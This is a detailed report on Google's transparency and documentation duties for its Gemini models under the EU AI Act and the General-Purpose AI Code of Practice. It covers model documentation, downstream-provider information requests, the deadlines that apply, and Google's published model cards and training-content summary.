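# Google's Transparency Obligations for Gemini under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

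## What Google signed and which Gemini models it covers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large, multi-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that follow the Code can use that to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Google has signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signature covers Gemini, the models that Google uses in its chatbot and AI search features and sells to other businesses through a programming interface. The Transparency chapter requires Google to document each Gemini model it places on the EU market, inform the companies that build on it, and answer requests from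 the regulator.

### Four duties in the Act, two in the chapter

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rule of thumb is that a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. It makes no difference whether that company has its seat inside the EU. Article 53(1) gives every provider four duties:

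- (a) The provider must draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. It hands this over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. National competent authorities, the member states' own AI Act supervisors, obtain it through the AI Office.
- (b) The provider must give information to downstream providers, the companies that build or intend to build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations.
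- (c) The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- (d) The provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model, the training-content summary.

The Transparency chapter covers only (a) and (b). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must share the technical documentation under (a), which includes computing resources and energy consumption, only on request, but must make the downstream information under (b) available without being asked. Providers of some freely licensed open models are exempt from both duties, but Google sells access to Gemini and does not release it under such a license.

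The Code has a chapter on the copyright policy but none on the training-content summary. Providers must draw up the summary on a template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025, and the law firm Clifford Chance stresses in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) that this template is mandatory, unlike the Code. Press coverage has often failed to separate the summary from the Code. For instance, a Reuters text that ran in Emirates 24/7's *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* gave issuing training-content summaries as an example of what the Code helps signatories to do. The mistake is understandable, since the summary is the only one of the four items that the Act requires a provider to publish, which makes it the easiest for outsiders to inspect. But even a summary thin enough to breach the Act does not breach the Transparency chapter, and a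 good one does not show that Google has kept its commitments under that chapter.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 53 bind providers whether or not they sign. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it may treat commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has to explain its own measures, for example through a gap analysis against the Code, and can expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, described the expected benefits of signing as lighter scrutiny and smaller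 fines. That is a little stronger than the Commission's wording, which says only that it "may" reduce a fine, depending on the circumstances.

Google's adherence to the Code does not conclusively prove that it complies with the AI Act. The AI Office can weigh adherence as evidence and, if it finds reason to, reject it. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity", under which the regulator starts by assuming that a company complies, for companies that follow harmonised standards. These are formal technical standards that are meant to eventually replace the Code. Signing the Code is also different from adhering to it. A company that signs but documents nothing has not shown that it complies, and the AI Office can measure its failure against the Code's precise text.

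### Google's announcement and its reservations

On 30 July 2025, three days before the duties began to apply, Google announced its decision in a blog post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* attributes the post to Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. Walker acknowledged that the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had. But he remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", citing departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

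Of Google's three reservations, the one about trade secrets bears most directly on the Transparency chapter, because the technical documentation describes how Google builds its models. It is also the one the law already addresses in part, since Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtains as a supervisor. None of the three reservations narrows what Google agreed to. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that the company would sign in full, without opting out of any measure.

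xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" in a statement reproduced in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the Code, having said that it set Europe "down the wrong path", as TechInformed reported. Both companies must still produce the documentation that Article 53 requires, but they can't use the Code to prove that they have done so. Google's position is simpler, but in one respect more exposed, because it has accepted a detailed list of what its documentation will contain.

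The Commission's records confirm that Google signed the code. Google was among the 26 first signatories that the Commission named on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies, including Google, without any limitation, and notes xAI's partial signature separately.

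### Three dates

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, for models that providers place on the market from that day. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the package did not change the start of enforcement. The 2027 deadline for older models also still applies.

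The European Commission says that the duties were fully in force during the year between the first two dates, and that only the power to punish was missing. It also promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and not as having broken the Code. A gap in Google's documentation in January 2026, for example, would therefore have been a shortfall under the Act but not a broken commitment. That allowance has now ended. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

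The date that applies to a model depends on when its provider placed it on the market. This means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Offering the model through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app counts. So does using it only internally, if the process it is used for is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others. Google could therefore owe documentation on a model that the public has never heard of, so its public list of models is not a reliable guide to which models its obligations cover.

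Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 27 June 2025, before the duties began on 2 August 2025. Google therefore has until 2 August 2027 to complete the documentation for this model, and an incomplete file today would not be a breach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, so the same deadline applies to that model.

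For Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, Google clearly had to have the documentation ready at launch. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page gives 18 November 2025 as the release date of a public preview. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which names the Dublin company Google Ireland Limited as the provider, also dates the model's arrival on the EU market to November 2025. A preview counts because the legal test is when a model first becomes available, whether or not it is finished. The AI Office has been able to enforce the documentation duty since August 2026.

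### When a new version is a new model

Google needs a complete set of documentation for each Gemini version that legally counts as a separate model. Its list of model cards has 19 Gemini entries dated from 18 November 2025 onwards, some of which cover several versions. Under the Commission's guidelines, these probably count as far fewer separate models.

The European Commission counts everything a provider develops from one "large pre-training run" as the same model. This run is the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities, and the model's life begins when the run begins. Later changes by the provider, such as fine-tuning the model for a specialism or training it further to reason better, don't create a new model, whether they happen before or after release. The provider must document each model and keep that documentation up to date throughout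 the model's life, so it must revise the existing documentation for a version made this way and draw up a new set for a model from a new pre-training run.

A company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose a Gemini model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Another company that used more than 10^25 operations to modify it would normally have to document the modification. Google could use the same amount on further training, or several times as much, and the Commission would still treat the result as the same model. The Commission decided this late. Clifford Chance recalls that earlier working documents applied the one-third threshold to the original provider as well. Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, interprets the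 final text to mean that the original provider's later work is "never a new model".

The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to a model throughout its lifecycle, so a version released after August 2025 keeps that deadline if it descends from a pre-training run whose model was already on the market by then. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, whose model card dates from October 2025, would keep the 2027 deadline if Google built it on an earlier 2.5 model. Clifford Chance says only that the text lends weight to this argument, and advises companies to look at all the available guidance before relying on it.

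That caution seems right, because the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a recital of the Act, which the Commission quotes, accepts that companies may fine-tune models "into new models". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticises the lack of a specific meaning for "significant change". It cites institutions that quickly and materially changed what a model could do by fine-tuning it with little data and far less than a third of the original computing power. It still advises providers to ask whether their work amounts to a new model, although on Orrick's reading the original provider need not ask this.

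Distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, are even harder to classify. The Commission mentions distillation as a reason why a model's boundaries are difficult to draw, but does not say whether a distilled model is part of its parent model or a separate one. Its annex on counting computing power refers to the parent model "whether or not" it is the same as the model in question, which allows either answer.

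How many sets of documentation Google owes for the Gemini 3 models depends on how it built the later ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so Google owes a set for it. In its training-content summary, Google describes the later members of what it calls the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. If "based on" means further training of the same network, one set, which Google must keep revising, covers them all. If for some of the smaller Flash models it means distillation into a network with its own pre-training run, Google may owe several. The AI Office would need the training records to find out which is the case.

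A model's version number also doesn't determine whether it needs its own documentation. Gemini 4 Argon, whose model card dates from October 2026, needs its own complete set of documentation if Google gave it a new large pre-training run. In that case, the documentation was due the day the model reached the EU market, when the Commission's enforcement powers were already in effect.

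## What the Transparency chapter requires Google to record and share

By signing the Code of Practice, Google committed to three documentation measures. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* sets them out in about two pages, followed by a form listing the information a signatory must have. The computer scientists Oliver and Bommasani led the working group responsible for the chapter.

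### Measure 1.1: documenting the model

By the time Google places a model on the EU market, it must have documented at least everything listed in the Model Documentation Form, the template at the end of the chapter. This information is called the Model Documentation. Google doesn't have to use the form itself, and could record the same information in a database or across several engineering documents.

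*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) was stricter, requiring each signatory to prepare a single document titled "Information and Documentation about the General-Purpose AI Model". The final text drops this requirement, which spares Google some paperwork but makes gaps harder to spot, because the AI Office can no longer start by checking whether a particular document exists.

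The written part is short, with recommended lengths in the *Model Documentation Form* adding up to about 3,000 words, of which about 1,100 are for downstream providers. The longest entries, at 400 words each, describe the main steps of training and the methods for detecting unsuitable data, such as illegal content. A company that has just trained a model should already know nearly all of this, so most of the work is getting the numbers right and ready by launch.

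Google must keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after it placed the model on the market. For Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the EU market in November 2025, that period ends in November 2035. If a later release such as Gemini 3.5 Flash legally counts as the same model, the same end date applies to its records.

In the third draft, the 10 years began only when the provider withdrew the model from the market. If Google withdrew a model five years after launch, it would have had to keep the old records until year 15 under that draft, but can discard them after year 10 under the final text. The final rule matches Article 54 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which requires non-EU providers' representatives in the EU to keep a copy of the technical documentation for 10 years from launch.

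### Measure 1.2: answering regulators and customers

When Google places a model on the market, it must publish contact information that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request the documentation. The chapter does not require Google to publish anything else.

The AI Office can request any part of the Model Documentation, along with additional information it needs for its tasks. Google must supply the most up-to-date version. The Code sets no fixed deadline because the Commission sets one in each request. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to also state its legal basis, its purpose and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

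National competent authorities would typically ask the AI Office for documentation while investigating a high-risk system that another company built on the model. The original Article 75 gave the AI Office at most 30 days to pass on the information it considered relevant.

The third draft limited the AI Office to elements that were "strictly necessary" for its work. The final measure drops "strictly", but this probably gives the AI Office little extra room, because the word remains in the introductory note and the form, and Article 78 of the Act also uses it.

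Downstream providers receive their share of the documentation without having to ask, and they can also request further information from Google. Google must provide it insofar as they need it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own obligations under the Act. It must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request, except in exceptional circumstances, which the chapter does not define. The third draft required answers only in "a timely manner", so customers now have a deadline to hold Google to. Companies that only intend to build on a model have the same rights, so a firm can ask its questions before it commits to Gemini.

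### Measure 1.3: keeping the records reliable

Google must control the documentation for quality and integrity, protect it from unintended alterations, and retain it as evidence that it has complied with the Act. The chapter encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards, but it names none and does not require an outside audit. A mistake in the figures for a Gemini model could therefore go unnoticed until the AI Office requested them and had something to compare them with. The form has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update. If Google fills these in honestly, the AI Office can see whether the form was last updated before the model's launch or after a request for the information.

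### Who receives which items

Crosses on the form mark who may receive each item. The table below lists the main items with the form's sample figures. These figures only illustrate the precision required and do not describe Gemini or any other single model.

| Item | Downstream providers (unasked) | National authorities (on request) | AI Office (on request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
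| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | Yes | No | No |
| Types, provenance and curation of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Range, such as 50–100 billion | Same range | 7.3 × 10^10 |
| Amount of training data | No | 3 × 10^13 tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens |
| Computation used for training | No | 10^24 operations | 2.4 × 10^25 operations |
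| Energy used for training | No | 1.0 × 10^2 megawatt-hours | 1.0 × 10^2 megawatt-hours |
| Reasons for key design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the data | No | Yes | Yes |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the word fragments that developers divide text into. Only the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters and the training computation to two significant figures. National authorities get only the order of magnitude of the computation, so they could not distinguish a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations from one trained with twice as many. The third draft had no coarser versions of the figures for computation, training time and data volume.

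The parameter ranges become less informative as models grow. A customer who learns that a model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters knows its size to within a factor of two, but the top range, "more than 1 trillion", would cover both a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

A range may not satisfy the Act. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XII*, which sets out the minimum information the law requires providers to give their customers, lists "the architecture and number of parameters" and doesn't mention ranges. Google could reasonably reply that the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate and that the duty to inform customers leaves room for protecting trade secrets, but the Code doesn't bind the courts.

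Google must record the amount of energy used in training and explain how it measured or estimated it. It must also report how much computation the model needs for a specified benchmark task, such as 5.1 × 10^17 operations. The form suggests generating 100,000 tokens as the task. The Commission can prescribe common measurement methods. Where it has not, each provider describes its own, so two companies' figures may be accurate but not comparable. A provider may write "N/A" for training energy if it lacks critical information from a hardware or computing supplier. Google would find that hard to justify, since it trains Gemini on its own chips.

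The form has no field for the results of testing the model. This is surprising because the AI Act's *Article 53* requires the technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", and the information for customers must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The third draft's form had fields for evaluations and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, but the final Code covers their additional documentation in the Safety and Security chapter. A customer would therefore learn from a completed form what kind of model Gemini is and how to connect to it, but very little about how well it works.

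### A recruitment tool built on Gemini

Suppose a firm in Rotterdam wants to use Gemini in a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants against a job description and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies such tools as high-risk even when recruiters can overrule the ranking, and notes that they could exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. A tool that only scheduled interviews would be exempt. The firm would be the provider of a high-risk system, and the rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

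Google should give the firm everything in the downstream column without being asked. The firm can then work out which file types Gemini accepts, how many CVs fit into one request and how to connect its software. It would also learn the broad types of source for the training data, such as web crawling or user data, and how Google cleaned and filtered that data.

The firm also needs to know whether Google allows Gemini to screen job applicants. The acceptable use policy may settle this. But in the description of uses, Google can list either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts. If it lists only restrictions and recruitment isn't among them, the firm has to infer that its tool is allowed.

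For a recruitment tool, the more important questions concern discrimination, such as whether Gemini scores the same CV differently when the name at the top is a woman's, or judges applications in Dutch less reliably than those in English. The downstream column covers neither. Google must document which languages and regions the training data covers and its measures against bias in that data, but the form reserves these entries for the authorities. The firm would have to request them, along with any relevant test results, as additional information under Measure 1.2.

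The firm would have a good case that it needs them, because discrimination is among the main reasons for regulating such tools. Google could answer that the firm can test the finished tool itself, which is partly true, but such tests would not reveal what Google had removed from the training data. Google could also point out that the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, but a firm that waited until then to ask would have designed its tool without the answers.

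Google may withhold trade secrets. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that a developer's method of choosing data sources is more likely to qualify than the datasets themselves, many of which come from public material. They also want "confidential business information", which the Act protects alongside trade secrets, to meet the same conditions, so that companies can't use the vaguer label to withhold more. They focus on the public summary of training content, but the same definition of a trade secret applies when a customer requests information.

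By that standard, Google could probably refuse to give the firm its filtering code or the exact training data mix and parameter count. It would have a weaker case for withholding a summary of how Gemini performs for different groups of applicants, because customers could discover much of that behaviour by testing and the summary would reveal little about how Google built the model. A general description of the bias measures should be safe to share, but the detailed filtering rules may not be.

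Google first decides for itself what to withhold. If the downstream firm disagrees, it can complain to the European Commission (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The complaint must give reasons, including the facts and the provisions concerned (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entitles the firm to express its views before the Commission closes them without a decision against Google. The same regulation protects Google's business secrets during the proceedings, so the firm might not see the documents it wanted even if its complaint succeeds.

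A national authority that later investigated the tool for discrimination could obtain Google's description of its bias measures through the AI Office. The authority might then know more about the model than the firm responsible for the tool.

### Confidentiality and the case for publication

The chapter would give the rejected applicants no right to any of this information. It only encourages signatories "to consider whether" they can disclose the documentation to the public, in whole or in part, so Google could publish none of it and still keep its commitment.

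Article 53(7) of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to all information obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). Authorities may request only strictly necessary data. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it.

The main argument for these rules is that they let the AI Office see details that Google could not safely publish. Exact figures for computation and data, and the reasons for Google's design choices, would help competitors copy its methods. Even the energy figure is sensitive, because a competitor could use it to estimate the computation. If every answer became public, Google would also have a reason to write as little as possible. Margoni and King accept the basic design, in which more sensitive information goes to fewer people, as a proportionate way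 to reconcile openness with secrecy.

They warn that without independent review of companies' trade-secret claims, the system could collapse into "self-certified opacity". They propose that the provider substantiate its claim and an authority then rule on it, giving reasons that a court can review. Their proposal follows the EU Court of Justice, which refused in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* to let a company use a blanket claim of trade secrecy to defeat a person's right of access. That case arose under data protection law, and the courts might not extend it to documentation that one company requests from another. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) also acknowledges that trade-secret claims make the Act harder to enforce.

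The case for secrecy is good for the exact computation and data figures, which the AI Office can use without anyone else seeing them. It is poor for most of the information meant for downstream companies, since Google owes it to any company that intends to build on Gemini, including possible competitors. It is less clear whether such a company may publish what it receives. The third draft's form expressly placed downstream providers under the confidentiality rules, while the final form mentions only the authorities. But the chapter's introductory note still says that all recipients must respect confidentiality.

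The bias measures are the hardest to justify keeping from the public. A general description of the recommended length, up to 200 words, would give competitors little to copy. Job applicants and the organisations that represent them could compare it with how the tools treat applicants.

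## What Google has published

The Transparency chapter lets Google keep its Model Documentation private, and no completed form for a Gemini model appears to be public. Google has published a contact page for people who want the documentation, a model card for each major Gemini release, and a summary of the content it used to train the Gemini 3 models. Of these, the chapter requires only the contact page.

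### The contact page

Google's online help centre has a page called *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, where the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers can ask questions about the information in the Model Documentation Form. The page cites Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter. Visitors first select which of the three groups they belong to. Google handles copyright complaints on a separate page.

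This is direct evidence that Google has met its duty to publish contact information. Google goes slightly further than the chapter requires, since a contact point is mandatory only for the AI Office and downstream providers. The reference to the form also suggests that Google organises its documentation around the Code's optional template.

It is less clear whether Google published the contact information on time. It was due when Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market in November 2025. The page was online by 31 May 2026 but has no publication date, so Google may have put it up on time or months late. The page was already online when Gemini 4 Argon came out in October 2026.

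The page doesn't show what happens after someone submits a question. Google has to answer downstream providers within 14 days in normal circumstances, but it doesn't have to publish how many requests it receives or how quickly it replies. An account from a company that asked and received no answer would be better evidence of how Google handles requests than anything on its website.

### The Gemini 3 Pro model card

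Google was publishing model cards long before it signed the Code. In the card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had included more information than in previous cards and hoped the additions on training data, distribution and intended uses would help developers.

For training data, the claim holds up. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, which the company last updated in September 2025, the description of the training data covers only what the data consisted of, such as web documents, code, images, audio and video. The Gemini 3 Pro card repeats much of this and adds where the data came from:

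- public datasets that anyone can download
- pages collected by crawlers, the programs that automatically visit and copy websites
- data licensed under commercial agreements
- data from users of Google's products, including their conversations with the model
- data that Google acquires or generates in its business, or gets from its workforce
- synthetic data, which AI models generate

Some of the card's wording seems to have been written with the form in mind, although Google never mentions the AI Act there. For example, Google states that "downstream providers" can reach the model through an API and need no particular hardware or software. The table below compares the card with the items that the form marks for downstream providers.

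| Item in the form | Google's answer in the card | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | November 2025 | Answered, without the day |
| Earlier model it builds on | None | Answered |
| Architecture | Sparse mixture-of-experts transformer | Answered |
| Number of parameters, as a range | None given | Absent |
| Inputs and maximum size | Text, images, audio and video, up to 1 million tokens | Answered |
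| Outputs and maximum size | Text, up to 64,000 tokens | Answered |
| Distribution channels and licence | Six channels, with links to terms of service | Answered |
| Acceptable use policy | Link to the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Answered |
| Intended uses | Agentic tasks, advanced coding, long documents, algorithm development | Vague |
| Systems suited or unsuited to the model | Four broad groups of unsuitable systems | Vague |
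| Technical means of integration | API, with links to instructions | Answered |
| Required hardware and software | None | Answered |
| Types of training data | Text, code, images, audio, video | Answered |
| Provenance of training data | Six kinds of source | Answered |
| Curation of training data | Deduplication and several filters | Vague |

The parameter range is the only item missing altogether. Customers can't easily work it out from the model's price or speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the cost of running the model is a poor guide to its total size. A recruitment firm could manage without this number, but Google must still give it to downstream providers somewhere because it is on the form.

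The answer on data curation is more of a problem in practice. In about 80 words, Google names deduplication, compliance with robots.txt (a file where website owners list pages that crawlers should avoid), and filters for safety and quality. It also says it filters out irrelevant or harmful content "on a case-by-case basis". It doesn't explain how it decides what is harmful, how much it removed, or whether the filters work equally well in different languages. The form asks only for a general description, so this might be enough, but a customer would learn little that distinguishes Gemini's data from that of most other large models.

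The entries on use also lack detail. Google lists recruitment neither among the intended uses nor among the systems it rules out, which include those that break the law, compromise security or spread misinformation. The Rotterdam firm that wants to rank job applicants would therefore have to ask Google.

The card is more useful on testing than a completed form would be, because the form has no field for results. Google reports benchmark scores, safety tests and the outcome of red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave. But it gives the results of its automated safety tests only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For instance, the score for safety across several languages moved by 0.2%, but a reader can't tell how often either model failed. Google also doesn't report any test of whether Gemini treats men's and women's CVs the same way.

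### Later model cards

Google's later model cards for the Gemini 3 models often contain less than the first one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture, training data and data processing, but that card doesn't give a parameter range either. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for distribution, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for architecture and data.

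According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer tracing the model's origins therefore has to work back through several model cards, and the chain gets longer with each release.

This is arguably reasonable if all these releases legally count as one model, since repeating the same paragraphs in every card would add nothing. But developers can't learn what has changed from a reference to an older card. If Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro on new kinds of data, for example, they couldn't find that out from its card.

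Google DeepMind's recent *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* relies less on earlier cards and has its own sections on hardware, software and distribution.

Google DeepMind dates the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model, to 13 October 2026. On the same day, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers were getting access to the model. The card's date does not show whether Google had completed the Model Documentation by then, as the chapter requires.

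### How customers might receive the rest

A gap in a public model card is not in itself a breach of the Code, because Google can give downstream providers the missing information privately. It could do so through a contract, a customer account or a document sent to developers.

There is little public sign of such a route, though. On Google Cloud's *EU AI Act* page, where a business customer might look first, the company promises that it "will continue to publish helpful information" to support customers' compliance. The page has no model documentation or link to the contact page, and it still describes the rules for general-purpose AI as upcoming. The Gemini 3 Pro card links to the API instructions and terms of service, which help with integration but do not replace the missing items.

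The contact page is the clearest route, but it can't be enough by itself. The *Model Documentation Form* states that providers should make the downstream information available "proactively", and Google isn't doing that if a company has to fill in a contact form to get the parameter range. A private route would also need to reach companies that are still deciding whether to use Gemini. Google could meet this part of its commitment by adding the range and a fuller paragraph on curation to the card.

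### The training-content summary

Google's summary of training content for the Gemini 3 Pro family relates to Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, not to the Code's Transparency chapter, but it shows how much detail Google gives when the law requires it to publish something.

The summary is version 1, dated 2 July 2026. Google names seven models in the family besides Gemini 3 Pro: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two image models (Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) and an audio model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live).

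Companies use the Commission's template to report the amount of data in broad bands. For text, Google chose the highest band, more than 10 trillion tokens, according to *EU AI Act*, an online dataset that compares companies' summaries. That puts Gemini 3 Pro in the same band as Meta's Muse Spark and above Microsoft's Phi-4 models, but the public can't tell from it whether Google used 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. The bands for images, audio and video are similarly wide, and the highest start at 1 billion images and 1 million hours of audio or video.

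Google's answer about crawled websites is much weaker. The European Commission expects large companies to list the top 10% of all the domains they scraped, so that publishers and other rightsholders can see whether their sites are likely to be included. Google names no domains, so a newspaper publisher cannot tell from the answer whether Gemini was trained on its articles. Google says that the most relevant domains include public websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors", and then describes what its crawlers do.

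Other entries have the same problem. The template asks for a list of large public datasets, but Google again describes sectors and names no dataset. It gives no start date for its collection of crawled data, only the model's knowledge cut-off of January 2025. It says the private datasets it obtained from third parties without a licence from rightsholders cover education, scientific reasoning and mathematics.

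Google confirms that it trains AI models on users' chats with the Gemini app, subject to its terms and to consent where the law requires it. It also points website owners to Google-Extended, a setting that lets them control whether Google may use content it crawls from their sites to train Gemini. It says the training data includes the EU's official languages but gives no figure for any individual language.

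Much of the text isn't specific to Gemini. Google published a second summary, dated 31 July 2026, for Gemma 4, a family of smaller models that people can download and run themselves. Its answer about crawled domains matches the Gemini summary's word for word. The two families may well share a lot of data, but a rightsholder can't tell from these answers where the data differs.

### One summary for a whole family

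Google covers the family with one summary, which the European Commission allows only if the content would be identical for each model and the provider clearly specifies which models it covers. Any later models trained on different data need their own summaries, which can be limited to the additional data.

Google's summary doesn't clearly meet either condition. It introduces its list of models with "such as", so it's unclear whether the summary also covers Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out later. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which tracks these summaries, counts both models as lacking one.

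One of Google's answers also suggests that the training data differed within the family. Asked which models on the market it had used to generate synthetic data, Google named the publicly available Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of them, so it can't have been trained on the others' output before its release. Google more likely trained later models partly on the output of earlier ones. If so, their training content differed, and Google should have described the additions separately. But the same sentence appears in the Gemma 4 summary, so it might be standard text that Google didn't adapt.

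### Seven months late

The summary was due by the time Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market in November 2025. On 9 December, Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the digital policy organisation Open Future reported in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that Google had published only a brief description in the model card, which fell far short of the template. They found the same problem at OpenAI and Mistral. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), published on 4 March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz named Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that still had not published a summary.

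Google was about seven and a half months late, counting from the public preview on 18 November 2025 to the date on the summary. It finished the document a month before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Open Future suggested in December that companies were stalling until then, and the date fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

The difficulty of writing the summary is a less convincing explanation. Google took its description of the pre-training data, its account of the filters and its entry on "other sources" almost unchanged from the November 2025 model card. The card's six kinds of source also closely match the template's headings. Google still had to choose the size bands and add some details about crawlers and synthetic data, but it left out the list of domains, which would probably have taken the most work.

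Open Future also saw the missing summaries as a sign of disregard for the Code, arguing that companies had committed to the summary by signing it. That goes too far, because the Act, not the Code, requires the summary. For the same reason, the Commission's first-year leniency towards signatories doesn't obviously excuse the delay.

The summary was hard to find even once it existed. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the researchers came across the page only by accident. According to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), Google links to its Gemma summary from its Transparency Report hub, which is separate from the model cards on its website. The European Commission says that a summary should be clearly visible on the provider's website and available alongside the model wherever the provider distributes it.

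The same question applies to Gemini 4 Argon. If it counts as a new model, its summary was due by 13 October 2026. In early December, AIAL listed only two summaries from Google, for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4. AIAL also did not list Gemini 4 among the models with missing summaries, so its list doesn't show whether Google has published one.

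## What outside reviewers and the AI Office have found

Outside reviewers have graded what Google publishes about Gemini. The most detailed review ranks Google around the middle of the large developers and far below the best small ones. None of the reviewers has seen the Model Documentation, which Google may keep confidential. The AI Office can demand this documentation. It began sending formal requests for information to AI companies in August 2026 but has not said which companies received them.

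### Grades for the training-content summary

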